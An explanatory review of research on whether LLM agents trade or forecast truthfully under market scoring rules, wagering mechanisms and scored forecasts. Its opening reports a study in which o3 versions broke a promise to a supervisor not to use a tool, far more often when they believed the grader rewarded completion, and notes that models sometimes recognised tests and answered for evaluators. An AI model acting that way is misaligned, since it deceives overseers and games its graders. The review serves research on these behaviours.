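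To measure this, they trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs, using invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding task. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

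| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version resembles the trader in the one-trade proof more than the early one does, because its behaviour depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. Such a model would have a reason to report honestly if it believed that a proper score determined its reward, but a reason to exaggerate if it believed that the grader favoured bold forecasts. Its behaviour might also depend on a grader other than the market, such as a monitoring program that reads its explanations.

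Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can also earn high rewards without representing the reward. Such a forecasting model might report its probabilities out of habit. The habit could persist in a market that paid for something else, but the organiser could not strengthen it by paying more.

This evidence comes from one training run of an older model, tested on coding rather than forecasting. The invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. But the method avoids a weakness of experiments that state a payoff in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a stated grader preference as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. A model given a scoring rule in its prompt could do the same.

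### Is "incentive" the right word?

On one view, profit is an incentive for any agent that behaves as if it were maximising expected profit, whatever happens inside it. Economists often treat firms this way. Yamin and colleagues offer a looser version for LLMs, in which an agent mostly chooses actions with high expected utility but makes some random errors or stays close to a default way of acting. They prove that if an agent's decisions pass both of their consistency checks, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some agent of this kind that really holds the stated beliefs.

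That result does not show what the agent values. To treat an LLM as a profit maximiser, a researcher also has to show that its orders change with the payoffs as profit maximisation predicts. For example, an agent with the same belief and the same starting price should buy ten times as many shares when b = 100 as when b = 10. An agent that buys 50 shares in both cases is not maximising profit, even if it always picks the correct side.

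The opposing view is that a model that never receives a payment cannot be said to have an incentive. Yamin and colleagues note that studies of people can assume they prefer more money, but that a similar assumption about an LLM is hard to justify. They also note that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A score that a researcher calculates after the model has answered can affect that answer only if the model expects to be scored or earlier training rewarded good scores. The same condition applies when *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own answers, describes the Brier score as "directly aligning incentives with honest uncertainty reporting".

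The first view is useful for predicting what an agent will do under payoffs like those in its tests, but the second is better for predicting what happens when the payoffs change. If an organiser doubles b, a human trader can expect to earn twice as much from the same information, and so has more reason to look for it. An LLM agent whose prompt does not mention b will not search any harder, although its owner may decide to pay for more searches or a better model.

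## What happened when LLM agents traded against a scoring-rule market maker?

Two experiments from 2026 put LLM agents into LMSR markets with b = 100. In Galanis's experiment, the agents received private information and chose their own orders. In the other, by Begin and colleagues, the agents stated an answer and a confidence, and code placed the bets. Only Galanis's experiment can show much about how agents respond to a scoring rule. Its evidence on truthfulness is indirect because Galanis recorded the agents' trades but not, systematically, their beliefs.

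### Three traders and three facts

Galanis ran 4,076 markets, each with three traders. Every market asked whether Company X would make a profit of more than 1 million in the next quarter. The answer depended on three facts, namely whether sales in countries A, B and C would exceed 1 million. Each fact had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others. The prompt described this setup and listed which facts each trader knew. Together, the three traders always knew enough to work out the answer.

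The experiment used four versions of the question. Facts A and B were true in all four, and C was false only in the Medium version.

| Version | What each trader knew | Rule for a Yes | Right answer | Honest prices of Yes, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are true | Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true | Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
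| Very Hard | The other two traders' facts | Exactly two are true | No | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The last column assumes that all three traders are myopic, move the price to their belief, and know that the others do the same. In the Easy version, the first trader learns that fact A is true. The answer is then Yes unless B and C are both false, so the right belief is 0.75. An honest trader buys 110 Yes shares to move the price there from 0.5. If A had been false, the honest price would have been 0.25, so the second trader can infer from a price of 0.75 that A is true. The second trader also knows that B is true, so the answer must be Yes, and moves the price to 1. The third trader then has no reason to trade. The first trader makes 41 pounds and the second makes 29.

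The Very Hard version is a form of the well-known logic puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat except their own. The first trader knows that B and C are true and puts the probability of Yes at 0.5, because the answer depends on A. If B and C had both been false, this trader would have known that the answer was No and moved the price to 0, so everyone can infer from a price of 0.5 that B or C is true. The second trader knows that A and C are true and also puts the probability at 0.5. If C had been false, the second trader would have worked out that B was true, known the answer and moved the price. By leaving the price alone, the second trader reveals that C is true. The third trader already knows that A and B are true, and can now conclude that all three are true and the answer is No.

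Galanis also varied the starting price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), the number of rounds (three, six or nine), the goal in the prompt, and whether agents could post public comments. Agents traded in a fixed order. Twelve teams, most of them three copies of one model, traded in 1,772 markets in January 2026. The models ranged from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. The same teams traded in a second wave of 1,728 markets, this time with a summary of the first wave's results. In April, teams using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro traded in another 576 markets.

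### How close the prices came

In the first wave, the median final price implied a probability for the right answer of almost 1 in the Easy and Medium versions, 0.73 in Hard and 0.5 in Very Hard. Prices in the stronger teams' markets followed the honest sequence closely in Easy and Medium but stayed near 0.5 in Hard and Very Hard. The weaker teams' prices ended near 0.75 in both Hard and Very Hard, although the right answer was Yes in Hard and No in Very Hard, so their apparent success in Hard probably came more from a habit of buying Yes than from inference.

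These prices depend on two abilities, trading on a belief and learning from other agents' trades. To separate them, the table compares the results with the price each market would have reached if every agent had honestly reported a belief based only on its own facts. A market counts as right if its final price was within 0.1 of the correct value of 0 or 1, and as badly wrong if it was within 0.1 of the opposite value.

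| Version | Final price if honest traders ignored each other | Right: January / April | Badly wrong: January / April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | 69% / 81% | 6% / 0% |
| Medium | 0 | 69% / 100% | 15% / 0% |
| Hard | 0.25 | 44% / 51% | 26% / 19% |
| Very Hard | 0.5 | 19% / 17% | 30% / 10% |

The April models did better than the January models in the first three versions. In the Very Hard version, they were right no more often, but 66% of their markets ended within 0.1 of 0.5, up from 38%. Galanis describes the newer models as indecisive where the older ones were confidently wrong, and compares their limit to one found in people, who rarely reason more than two steps about what others know.

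The April result is more encouraging about truthfulness than it sounds, because an agent that knows two true facts and can't interpret the other trades should believe 0.5 and, if honest, leave the price there. Most of the April markets in the Very Hard version are consistent either with agents that reported their beliefs truthfully but learned too little from each other, or with agents that moved the price to 0.5 because they were unsure what to do.

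An odd result about starting prices may have a similar explanation. Among the least accurate Very Hard markets, those that started at 0.3 had larger final errors, although 0.3 was closer to the right value of 0. When the price starts at 0.3, a first trader who believes the probability is 0.5 has to buy Yes shares to report that belief. Others may then take the purchase as evidence for Yes, even though only the new price carries information. Galanis found no average effect of the starting price, as the theory predicts, but the test had little power to detect one.

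### A last trader who knew the answer

The Medium version comes closest to testing the one-trade result directly. The third trader knew that C was false, so the answer could not be Yes, whatever the others knew. This trader also had the last turn in every market, and in three-round markets it traded only once, so it could not gain later by misleading anyone.

In 9% of the three-round Medium markets in January, the final price gave the right answer almost no chance, because the agent that knew the answer either failed to correct an extreme price or created one itself. Neither risk aversion nor lack of money should have stopped this agent from correcting the price. It faced no risk, because it knew the answer, and it had 1,000 pounds. Even if the other agents had pushed the price of Yes almost to 1, bringing it down to 0.1 would have cost 230 pounds.

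The agent may have misread its private information, misunderstood the shares or ignored its instructions, but bluffing cannot explain these failures. The April models made no such mistakes in their 144 Medium markets. This is good evidence that stronger models act correctly on a simple, certain belief in an LMSR, but weaker evidence about how they act on beliefs such as 0.7, where a trader must stop at the right price as well as choose the right side.

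### Why most traders lost money

If everyone had followed the honest sequence, the average trader would have made 25 pounds. In the first wave, the average trader lost 46.

| Trading position | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | −58 |
| Second | 14 | −100 |
| Third | 52 | 20 |

An honest, rational trader can lose money in a single market. In the Hard version, an honest first trader moves the price of Yes down to 0.25 and loses an average of 64 pounds, because Galanis always made the right answer Yes. If the three facts had varied at random, the same trade would have made money on average. The predictions in the table already allow for this, so the gap between predicted and actual profits reflects departures from the honest sequence. The gap does not show which traders departed first, because one agent that overshoots can cause an honest trader who follows it to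 misread the price and lose money.

The average loss can also be used to check the reported forecasting errors, because the traders' combined profit depends only on the first and last prices. A combined loss of 138 pounds per market implies an average logarithmic error of about 2.1 at the close, but Galanis reports 5.2. The difference probably comes from rounding. Where a recorded price had rounded to 0, the calculation would have replaced it with 10^−15, giving an error of 34.5, but three traders with 3,000 pounds between them could not have pushed an LMSR price that low. The medians do not have this problem, so they are a better guide to how the markets performed.

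More capable agents made more money, but mainly at the expense of weaker ones. Galanis scored the January models on an index of general ability, with results ranging from 7 to 46. An agent's profit rose by about 14 pounds with each extra point on its own score and fell by 11 pounds with each extra point on its team's average. Only Gemini 3 Flash made money on average. Profits can also be concentrated among human traders. Bossaerts and colleagues, whom Galanis cites, found that informed traders were a small minority in LMSR markets with human traders, and that only they made the profits that theory predicts for them.

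### A trader that bought past its own belief

The instructions told each agent to determine its belief q and then choose an action, but the reply had no field for q. The main results compare prices with the right answer rather than with each agent's belief.

Some agents stated q in their private justifications anyway. Galanis prints part of the record of one Easy market. It had six rounds and a starting price of 0.5, and the prompt told agents to maximise profit over all rounds. The first trader worked out that q was 0.75. It then bought 534 Yes shares, which moved the price to about 0.995, and wrote that this price was "still below my true belief".

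| | Buy 110 shares | Buy 534 shares |
|---|---|---|
| New price | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Cost | £69 | £465 |
| Expected profit at a belief of 0.75 | £13 | −£65 |
| Profit when the answer was Yes | £41 | £69 |

The first trader had a correct belief and a list of how far various orders would move the price, but it still chose an order that should have lost money on average. It made more than an honest trader would have because the answer was Yes. The next two traders each bought 500 more shares, and the price stayed close to 1. The market succeeded by the usual measure, although the price after the first trade was far from what the first trader believed.

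On its second turn, the same agent wrote that q was still 0.75, well below the price of 1.00. At that belief, its 534 shares had an expected value of about 400 pounds, but it held them when it could have sold them for almost 534 pounds. Holding would have been reasonable if the agent had concluded from the other traders' purchases that Yes was certain, but then its stated belief was out of date.

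One market can't establish how common such mistakes were, but it shows why a final price is poor evidence of whether agents traded truthfully. A first trader that moves the price to 0.995 may believe 0.995, may believe 0.75 and choose the wrong order, or may be trying to mislead the others. Only a record of the trader's belief, q, would help distinguish these cases, and even that record could be false. The experiment's published files contain every private justification, so researchers could compare the beliefs that some agents stated there with their trades. The first trade in each market would be the best place to start, because the right belief at that point follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on interpreting other agents' behavior.

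### Signs of strategy without a plan

The prompt set a myopic goal in half the markets, and in the other half it told agents to pursue total profit and consider how their trades would affect other traders' beliefs. The change had no detectable effect on accuracy. In the Very Hard version, the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to raise a typical market's probability for the right answer from 0.5 to about 0.72. In the Hard version, it could have missed even a change that made the typical market perfectly accurate.

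Ostrovsky's theorem implies that, for questions like these, the price should eventually reflect all the traders' information whether or not they are strategic, so the accuracy of the final price is a poor test of strategic trading. Strategic traders with independent facts should withhold information or mislead others on their early turns and trade honestly on their last. The clearest sign of strategy would therefore be a difference in early prices between the two prompts.

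Galanis looked for strategy in the agents' messages instead. Private justifications averaged 84 words and public comments 40. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each comment revealed the agent's private fact, withheld it or stated the opposite. Agents often withheld information, but those told to think ahead were no less candid than those told to ignore the future, who would have had no reason to hide anything if they understood the prompt.

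Candour also varied from round to round. The table gives the odds of a less candid comment in nine-round markets, compared with round 1.

| Round | Trader | Has another turn? | Odds of a less candid comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second | Yes | 0.68 |
| 3 | Third | Yes | 0.52 |
| 4 | First | Yes | 0.89 |
| 5 | Second | Yes | 0.85 |
| 6 | Third | Yes | 0.54 |
| 7 | First | No | 0.83 |
| 8 | Second | No | 0.94 |
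| 9 | Third | No | 0.62 |

Although this resembles a sensible strategy of keeping information private until the game is nearly over, Galanis concludes that the agents imitate strategic behaviour without working backwards from their own last turn. A trader that planned ahead would still be guarded in round 6, because it would trade again in round 9. The first and second traders could safely reveal their facts in rounds 7 and 8, their last turns, yet they became no more candid than usual. Since some of the markets ended after three or six rounds, the agents behaved as if any round divisible by three might be the last.

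The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against planning. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belonged to the third trader, who may have been more candid for some other reason, such as having just read two new comments. The published example prompt gives only the length of its own market, so an agent in a nine-round market had little reason to expect the market to end after round 6. Galanis acknowledges that position and round number can't be fully separated, but points out that neither explanation involves agents planning around their own remaining turns.

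Staying silent on a last turn is also weaker evidence than revealing a fact in round 6. Revealing a fact after one's last trade doesn't change one's profit, so a selfish planner could reveal it or stay silent. But a planner would not reveal a valuable fact three rounds before trading again unless it expected the others to ignore the comment.

Short public comments may not be strategic. The prompt had agents write two separate explanations and labelled one private, which could lead them to say less in the public one. When Galanis gave agents the results of the first wave, including the finding that comments did not affect accuracy, the odds of a less candid comment more than doubled, but accuracy did not improve. So agents change what they say in response to information about the market, even though asking them to be strategic made no clear difference.

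None of this is direct evidence that agents made false reports to the market maker. An LMSR pays agents for their trades, not their comments, so an agent can lie in a comment and still trade honestly. To find out whether agents misreport to the market maker, a researcher would have to compare their trades with their beliefs.

### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues instead tested whether a market of LLM agents gives more accurate answers than a single agent. They gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The copies traded in random order for three rounds per question. Each started with 100 dollars and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions.

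The market's answer was right about 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy working alone. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better. The correlation between the errors of two honest copies was 0.70, where 1 would mean they always made the same mistakes.

To express this as a number of forecasters, Begin and colleagues used a formula from survey sampling. If N errors have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N times the variance of one error. That equals the variance of an average of

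N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent errors. With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, the result is about 1.4. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4, so a thousand copies would add almost nothing to ten. Begin and colleagues note that the formula describes right and wrong answers and that nobody has derived a link to LMSR prices.

The 0.70 correlation comes from markets that also contained hostile agents. In markets with only honest copies, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.68. It was 0.40 between different models of about the same size, so models from several developers share some mistakes.

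In the comparisons between stages of training, a high correlation between copies' errors mostly means that the model answers each question the same way every time. If its answer to each question never varied, the correlation would be 1, however accurate the model was.

| Model | Correlation before preference training | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
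| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

Preference training with DPO made the model's mistakes more repeatable in all three cases. The Princeton model changed the most, but it was barely better than guessing before DPO, and random guesses do not correlate. The Tulu results are more convincing because those models already had some skill by then. DPO also raised Tulu 3 70B's accuracy by ten points, so a developer would be unwise to skip it just to make the copies disagree more.

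### Independent errors are not a condition for honesty

The proof that honesty is optimal for agents who trade only once doesn't require their errors to be independent, although Begin and colleagues present independent errors as the basis of prediction markets' theoretical guarantees. Independence does affect how much a crowd knows. Suppose ten copies of a model all believe 0.7 and the price is 0.5. The first does best to move the price to 0.7, and the other nine do best to leave it there. All ten have traded truthfully, but the price reflects only one opinion, so an observer who took it as the agreement of ten independent experts would be too confident in it. Correlation affects the incentive to be honest only when traders can trade again, and even then similar information can favour honesty.

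The experiment could not have tested that incentive anyway. Honest agents were instructed to "Find Truth, bet on it", not to make money. The code then sized each bet by the gap between the agent's stated confidence and the price, and under this rule an agent does not maximize its expected profit by stating its true belief. An agent with $100 that believes 0.7 and faces a price of 0.5 expects to make $5.70 if it states 0.7. If it claims to be certain, the code bets $50, which moves the price to almost exactly 0.7 and raises the expected profit to $8.20. So although the LMSR rewards truthful trades, the code removes the incentive to state beliefs truthfully.

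The agents usually stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1, however accurate they were. The prompt did not describe the betting rule, so there is no reason to think they had worked out that exaggerating would be profitable, and overconfidence is the simpler explanation.

### Agents told to bet against the truth

In some markets, Begin and colleagues replaced honest agents with adversaries instructed to identify the right answer and bet on the wrong one. They compared the results with a debate in which the agents read one another's arguments before answering again.

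| Honest agents / adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 68% | 74% |
| 5 / 5 | 59% | 67% |
| 2 / 8 | 59% | 50% |
| 1 / 9 | 60% | 44% |

The market did worse than debate when most agents were honest but held up better when most were hostile. This may be partly because agents that bet on wrong answers lose money and have less to bet on later questions, whereas a debater that has misled others can keep arguing. The adversaries also had to find the right answer before betting against it, so a model that is wrong 30% of the time will sometimes bet on the truth by accident.

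Begin and colleagues then made the adversaries skip a bet whenever the price of the right answer was above 0.65. Accuracy rose from 55% to 77% with eight adversaries and from 58% to 75% with nine. They describe this as self-deterrence, because overturning a confident price in an LMSR is expensive. But their code applied the rule, so the agents did not weigh the cost themselves. The result shows that a market is more accurate when its adversaries place about 45% fewer bets. The experiment did not test whether an LLM with a stake in a false price would stop when manipulation became expensive.

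### A market framework with no payments

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a "market-making framework" for LLMs that might seem to offer more evidence. One model, the market maker, answers a question with a claim, a reason and a number between 0 and 1. A copy of the model, the trader, then writes a one-sentence argument to change that number, and the market maker reconsiders. In one example, the market maker's claim is that using dishwashing liquid to clean dishes is certainly not wrong, and the trader writes an argument to strengthen or weaken that claim.

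The method improved accuracy by up to 10% over asking a model once, on questions about facts, ethics and common sense. But the trader buys no shares, and neither model is scored against the right answer. The trader is prompted to "maximally raise or lower" the prediction. In an LMSR, an agent with an outside stake in the price has to weigh that stake against the trading loss from misreporting. This trader has only the stake, so its best argument is the most persuasive one, whether or not it is true. The better answers may show that models benefit from seeing a second argument, but they are not evidence that market payments make agents truthful.

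### Evidence from markets with order books

Other researchers have put LLMs into markets where agents trade with each other. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic laboratory experiments in which buyers and sellers post offers, using LLM agents instead of people. Prices converged to the efficient level more slowly than in human markets, or did not converge at all. Agents' decisions also differed considerably between model families and between buyers and sellers.

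*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) studied an asset whose true value the experimenters controlled. According to Galanis's summary, the LLMs kept prices near that value, while people in the same kind of experiment usually produced bubbles. Pricing an asset with a known value is easier than inferring private facts from other agents' trades, so this result does not conflict with the failures in the Very Hard markets.

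A closer comparison is *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), in which ten GPT-5.2 agents with private signals traded through an order book. Each agent's prompt assigned it a risk tolerance. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance rarely entered the prediction market and put most or all of their money into other investments, so the final experiment excluded them. An organiser who wants an agent's information cannot assume that the agent will trade, since a few words in its prompt may determine whether it does. A very cautious agent could still prefer to stay out of an LMSR market, even though the market maker always takes the other side of a trade.

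These experiments provide limited evidence about scoring rules because they used a different mechanism. For the same reason, results from scoring-rule markets provide limited evidence about order books. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that the prediction markets with substantial real trading run on order books, and that Polymarket moved to one from an automated market maker. An agent that trades honestly in Galanis's LMSR may behave differently on an order book, because it must also choose what price to offer and guess who will accept.

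## Which changes to the mechanism or the agent restore truthful reports?

To report truthfully in a prediction market, an agent has to interpret other agents' trades, choose an order, and forgo any profit it could make by misleading the next trader. Most proposed fixes relieve the agent of one or more of these tasks.

### One report and one wager

In a wagering mechanism, every agent submits a probability and a bet before seeing anyone else's. Nobody trades afterwards, so a bluff has no later trade to pay for it. Nicolas Lambert and colleagues devised the standard version, the weighted-score wagering mechanism, for human forecasters. If agent i reports p_i and bets w_i, and outcome y occurs, the agent receives

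w_i [s(p_i, y) − Σ w_j s(p_j, y) / Σ w_j],

where s is a proper scoring rule. Agents gain if they score better than the average, which counts each agent in proportion to its bet. The payouts sum to zero, so the organiser risks nothing.

The average includes the agent's own score, which causes a problem. Let W be the total of all bets and W_−i the total without agent i's. The payout is then equal to

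w_i (W_−i / W) [s(p_i, y) − b_−i],

where b_−i is the weighted average score of the other agents. Suppose Ana believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and bets 10 dollars. She expects Ben, who already knows the answer, to bet 30 dollars if it is Yes and 10 if it is No. The fraction W_−i/W is 0.75 after Yes and 0.5 after No, so her score counts for more when the answer is Yes. Her best report is 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25), or 0.6. If other people had bet another 960 dollars, the fraction would hardly vary and her best report would be 0.50005.

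Lambert and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming immutable beliefs, meaning that agents would not change their minds when they see the others' reports. Ana clearly would change hers, and LLM agents should too, since a rival's large bet may mean that the rival found an article the others missed.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, remove the assumption with a payout they call WALLA:

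w_i [s(p_i, y) − b_−i − c w_i],

where c is a positive constant. The baseline b_−i depends only on the outcome and on what the other agents reported and bet. Agent i's expected payout is

w_i {E[s(p_i, Y)] − E[b_−i] − c w_i},

and p_i appears only in the first expectation. Because s is strictly proper, that expectation is highest when p_i is the agent's belief. This holds whatever the others do, whatever the agent has bet (as long as it has bet something), and whether or not the others' reports would change its mind. Truthful prediction is therefore a dominant strategy.

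An agent's best bet depends on the other agents. If an agent bets w_i and expects to beat the baseline by A, its expected payout is w_i A − c w_i², which is highest at w_i = A/(2c). An agent that expects to do worse than the baseline should bet nothing. The organiser then averages the forecasts, weighted by the bets.

For yes-or-no questions, Luo and colleagues' experiments used the score 1 − (p − x)², where x is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and set c to one half. Suppose a payout of 1 is worth 1,000 dollars, an agent believes 0.7, and all the others report 0.5. The agent expects to beat the baseline by 0.2², or 0.04, so it bets 0.04 and expects to make 80 cents. That is a weak incentive, given that the organiser could lose up to 500 dollars. In an LMSR with b = 100, an agent with the same belief expects to make 8.2 dollars, and the organiser risks only 69. Changing c does not help, because it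 scales the agent's profit and the organiser's maximum loss equally.

Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. The first is the average of the other agents' scores, which can let an agent that knows nothing make a sure profit when the others disagree. For example, if two others bet equal amounts and report 0.2 and 0.8, their average score is 0.66 whatever the outcome, while a report of 0.5 always scores 0.75. The second is the score of the others' average forecast. That forecast is 0.5 in this example, so the sure profit disappears. But an agent may then gain when a rival's forecast improves, because one better forecast can make the average worse.

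### What WALLA's experiments tested

Luo and colleagues used four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters and left them unchanged. They took each model's forecast directly from its token probabilities. They then trained a small added network on the payouts to choose the bet from the model's activations.

In one test, copies of a medical model answered yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and one copy, chosen at random, also received the relevant abstract. In a second test, copies of Gemma 2 9B forecast invented events, and one copy received evidence that tended to move the correct forecast from 10% or 90% towards 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the pooled answers in the first test and the average error of the pooled probability in the second.

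| Weights | Medical: 4 copies | Medical: 8 copies | Invented events: 4 copies | Invented events: 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71.7% | 67.2% | 33 points | 41 points |
| Each copy's confidence | 79.2% | 76.9% | 44 points | 45 points |
| WALLA bets | 87.0% | 87.1% | 9 points | 24 points |

A copy with the abstract was right 87.6% of the time on its own, so the bets picked out the informed copy almost perfectly. Weighting by confidence failed on the invented events because the informed copy was the least certain. WALLA always gave the informed copy the largest weight, but WALLA's error still grew with the number of copies, probably because many small bets by uninformed copies added up.

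These are good results for choosing weights, but they don't show whether the models would report honestly, because the models had no opportunity to misreport. The bets were also not optimal. On a general knowledge test, all four models lost money on average, two of them by too much to be chance, although each could have avoided any loss by betting nothing. The theorem also assumes that an agent has a settled belief and wants the payout.

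WALLA also allows two kinds of manipulation. Suppose everyone believes 0.5 and therefore bets almost nothing. An owner with two agents can have one report 1 with a negligible bet, which lowers the other's baseline. The second agent reports 0.5 honestly, bets 0.25 and expects to make 31 dollars, about 40 times what the well-informed agent above could earn. The owner therefore gains from the first agent's false report, even though each agent would still maximise its own expected payout by reporting honestly.

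An agent with an outside stake in the forecast can exploit the same situation. If it reports 1 and bets 0.01 while the others bet almost nothing, the pooled forecast jumps to nearly 1 at an expected cost of 2.55 dollars. Rivals who expected this would bet heavily against it, but they must submit their bets before they can see it happen.

### Paying for evidence instead of probabilities

One-shot forecasts also lose information that traders could have combined. Suppose Ana and Ben each see a different fair coin land heads, and the question is whether both coins landed heads. Each honestly reports 0.5, so any weighted average of their reports is also 0.5. In an honest market, Ben would infer from Ana's trade that her coin landed heads and move the price to 1.

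Conitzer's mechanisms avoid this loss because agents report their evidence and a program calculates the probability. The mechanisms differ in how they divide the payment, which matters when agents are copies with the same information. Suppose two agents have the same tip, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and the event happens. With a logarithmic score and b = 100, the payments are as follows.

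| Payment for each agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of its evidence alone | 33.6 | 33.6 | 67.3 |
| Improvement on earlier reports | 33.6 | 0 | 33.6 |
| Average improvement over every possible order (the Shapley value) | 16.8 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Loss in score if its report were removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is an agent's best strategy whatever the others know, as long as they are honest. But it pays two identical agents nothing, because either report makes the other redundant, so neither gains by reporting. Under the other three mechanisms, honesty is best only on average over what the others might know. The two that pay for improvements also require the others to be honest. Scoring each agent's evidence alone doesn't require this, but it pays twice for the same information.

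Conitzer also proposes dividing participants into two groups, so the program no longer needs a prior probability for everything agents might report. "Information agents" describe what they know in ordinary language, one at a time. After each statement, "probability agents" trade in an MSR, and the information agent receives a reward equal to the resulting improvement in the forecast's score.

Conitzer found it hard to imagine a mechanism that could turn arbitrary statements into probabilities. LLMs now do this routinely, so they could serve as the probability agents. But an information agent that expected them to underreact would gain by exaggerating its evidence, and it could do so to some extent through its choice of words, because LLMs tend to react differently to different wordings.

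### Sealed forecasts without trades

An organiser who wants forecasts from LLM agents can also skip the market and score the forecasts directly. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a system that does this for questions from Polymarket. Each agent first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to its forecasts without revealing them. After the deadline, it publishes the forecasts, and software checks them against the fingerprint. Agents therefore cannot copy one another or revise their answers.

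The system calculates a Brier score and an "Alpha" score, which is the Brier score of Polymarket's price at the deadline minus the agent's Brier score. Apart from scale, Alpha is what a quadratic MSR would pay for moving the market price to the agent's forecast. But every agent here starts from the same price, whereas each trader in an MSR starts from the price the previous trader left.

This removes the effects of bluffing, budgets and badly chosen orders, which trading profit mixes with forecasting skill. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that the six models in *Prediction Arena* lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket.

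Without those complications, luck still obscures skill. If an event has probability q, the price is r and the forecast is p, the variance of Alpha on one question is

4q(1 − q)(r − p)².

If events have even odds and forecasts differ from the market price by 15 points, an organiser needs about 350 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average Alpha of 0.02, and about 1,400 for 0.01. An agent whose forecasts differ from the price by that much and are exactly right has an average Alpha of only 0.0225, so an organiser needs hundreds of questions to reliably detect the skill of even a near-perfect agent under these conditions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have so far reported only simulated results. Their best simulated agent had an Alpha of 0.005 after 350 questions, with a standard error of 0.004, which is too small to distinguish from luck.

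Agents in Foresight Arena earn a public track record instead of money. Because anyone can register an agent, an owner could enter 20 versions and advertise the luckiest. An owner could also move the market price just before the deadline. If an event has a 50% chance and the owner pushes the price from 50 to 60 cents, an honest forecast of 0.5 earns an average Alpha of 0.01 instead of zero. Foresight Arena uses heavily traded markets, which makes moving the price expensive.

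### Letting ordinary code place the trade

An organiser or owner who needs to keep the LMSR can change the agent instead. The owner's software prompts the model for a probability in several separate conversations, varying the wording and sequence of the evidence. It then averages the answers and calculates the order with the formula given earlier, b times the difference between the log odds of the average and those of the price.

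Suppose the answers are 0.62, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, the price is 0.5 and b = 100. The average is 0.71, so the software buys 89.5 Yes shares for 54.5 dollars. The model never sees the shares, so it can't confuse them with dollars or buy the wrong side. This setup would have stopped the trader in Galanis's market from buying far past its own belief. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole combination in an LMSR, but each part addresses a failure that researchers have measured.

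Averaging introduces a new incentive problem if the model cares about the trade's profit and knows how the software works. Suppose the software averages answers from three separate conversations, and in one of them the model arrives at 0.7 but expects the other two answers to be 0.6. An honest answer would move the price to 0.63. To move it to 0.7, the model would have to answer 0.9.

Taking the median instead removes this incentive. If the median is below the model's belief in one conversation, its honest answer there is already above the median, so a higher answer would change nothing and a lower one could only move the median further from that belief. The same reasoning applies when the median is above the model's belief. The simplest precaution is to ask for a probability without mentioning the other answers.

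Neither method corrects an error that all the answers share. Moving a correct price of 0.7 to 0.8 still costs 2.8 dollars on average, while stopping halfway, at 0.75, would cost only 64 cents. If 0.8 were correct, stopping halfway would earn an average of 1.87 dollars instead of 2.57. The owner needs a record of the model's past forecasts to decide how far to trust it.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend averaging across different models, which may make different mistakes. Averaging can make forecasts too moderate, even if each model is well calibrated. When Luo and colleagues calibrated all four of their models, WALLA's accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 81.2% to 82.5%, but the pooled forecast's calibration error rose from 7.6 to 10.6 percentage points. Without that calibration, using a geometric instead of an arithmetic mean to combine the models' forecasts cut the error from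 7.6 to 2.1 points and lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 80.3%.

With this repair, the trade is truthful as long as the stated probability is. An auditor has to check that the model stated the probability it believed and that the owner's code traded on that probability.

### When nobody will learn the answer

All these designs need an outcome to score against. Some questions, such as whether a piece of code is well written, may never have a decisive outcome. Peer prediction instead pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

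Its best-known form is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. If a fraction x_k of respondents give answer k, and the geometric mean of their predictions for it is y_k, everyone who gave that answer earns

ln(x_k / y_k),

plus a separate payment for an accurate prediction. If 60% answer Yes and the mean prediction was 45%, each Yes earns 0.29. The mechanism thus rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

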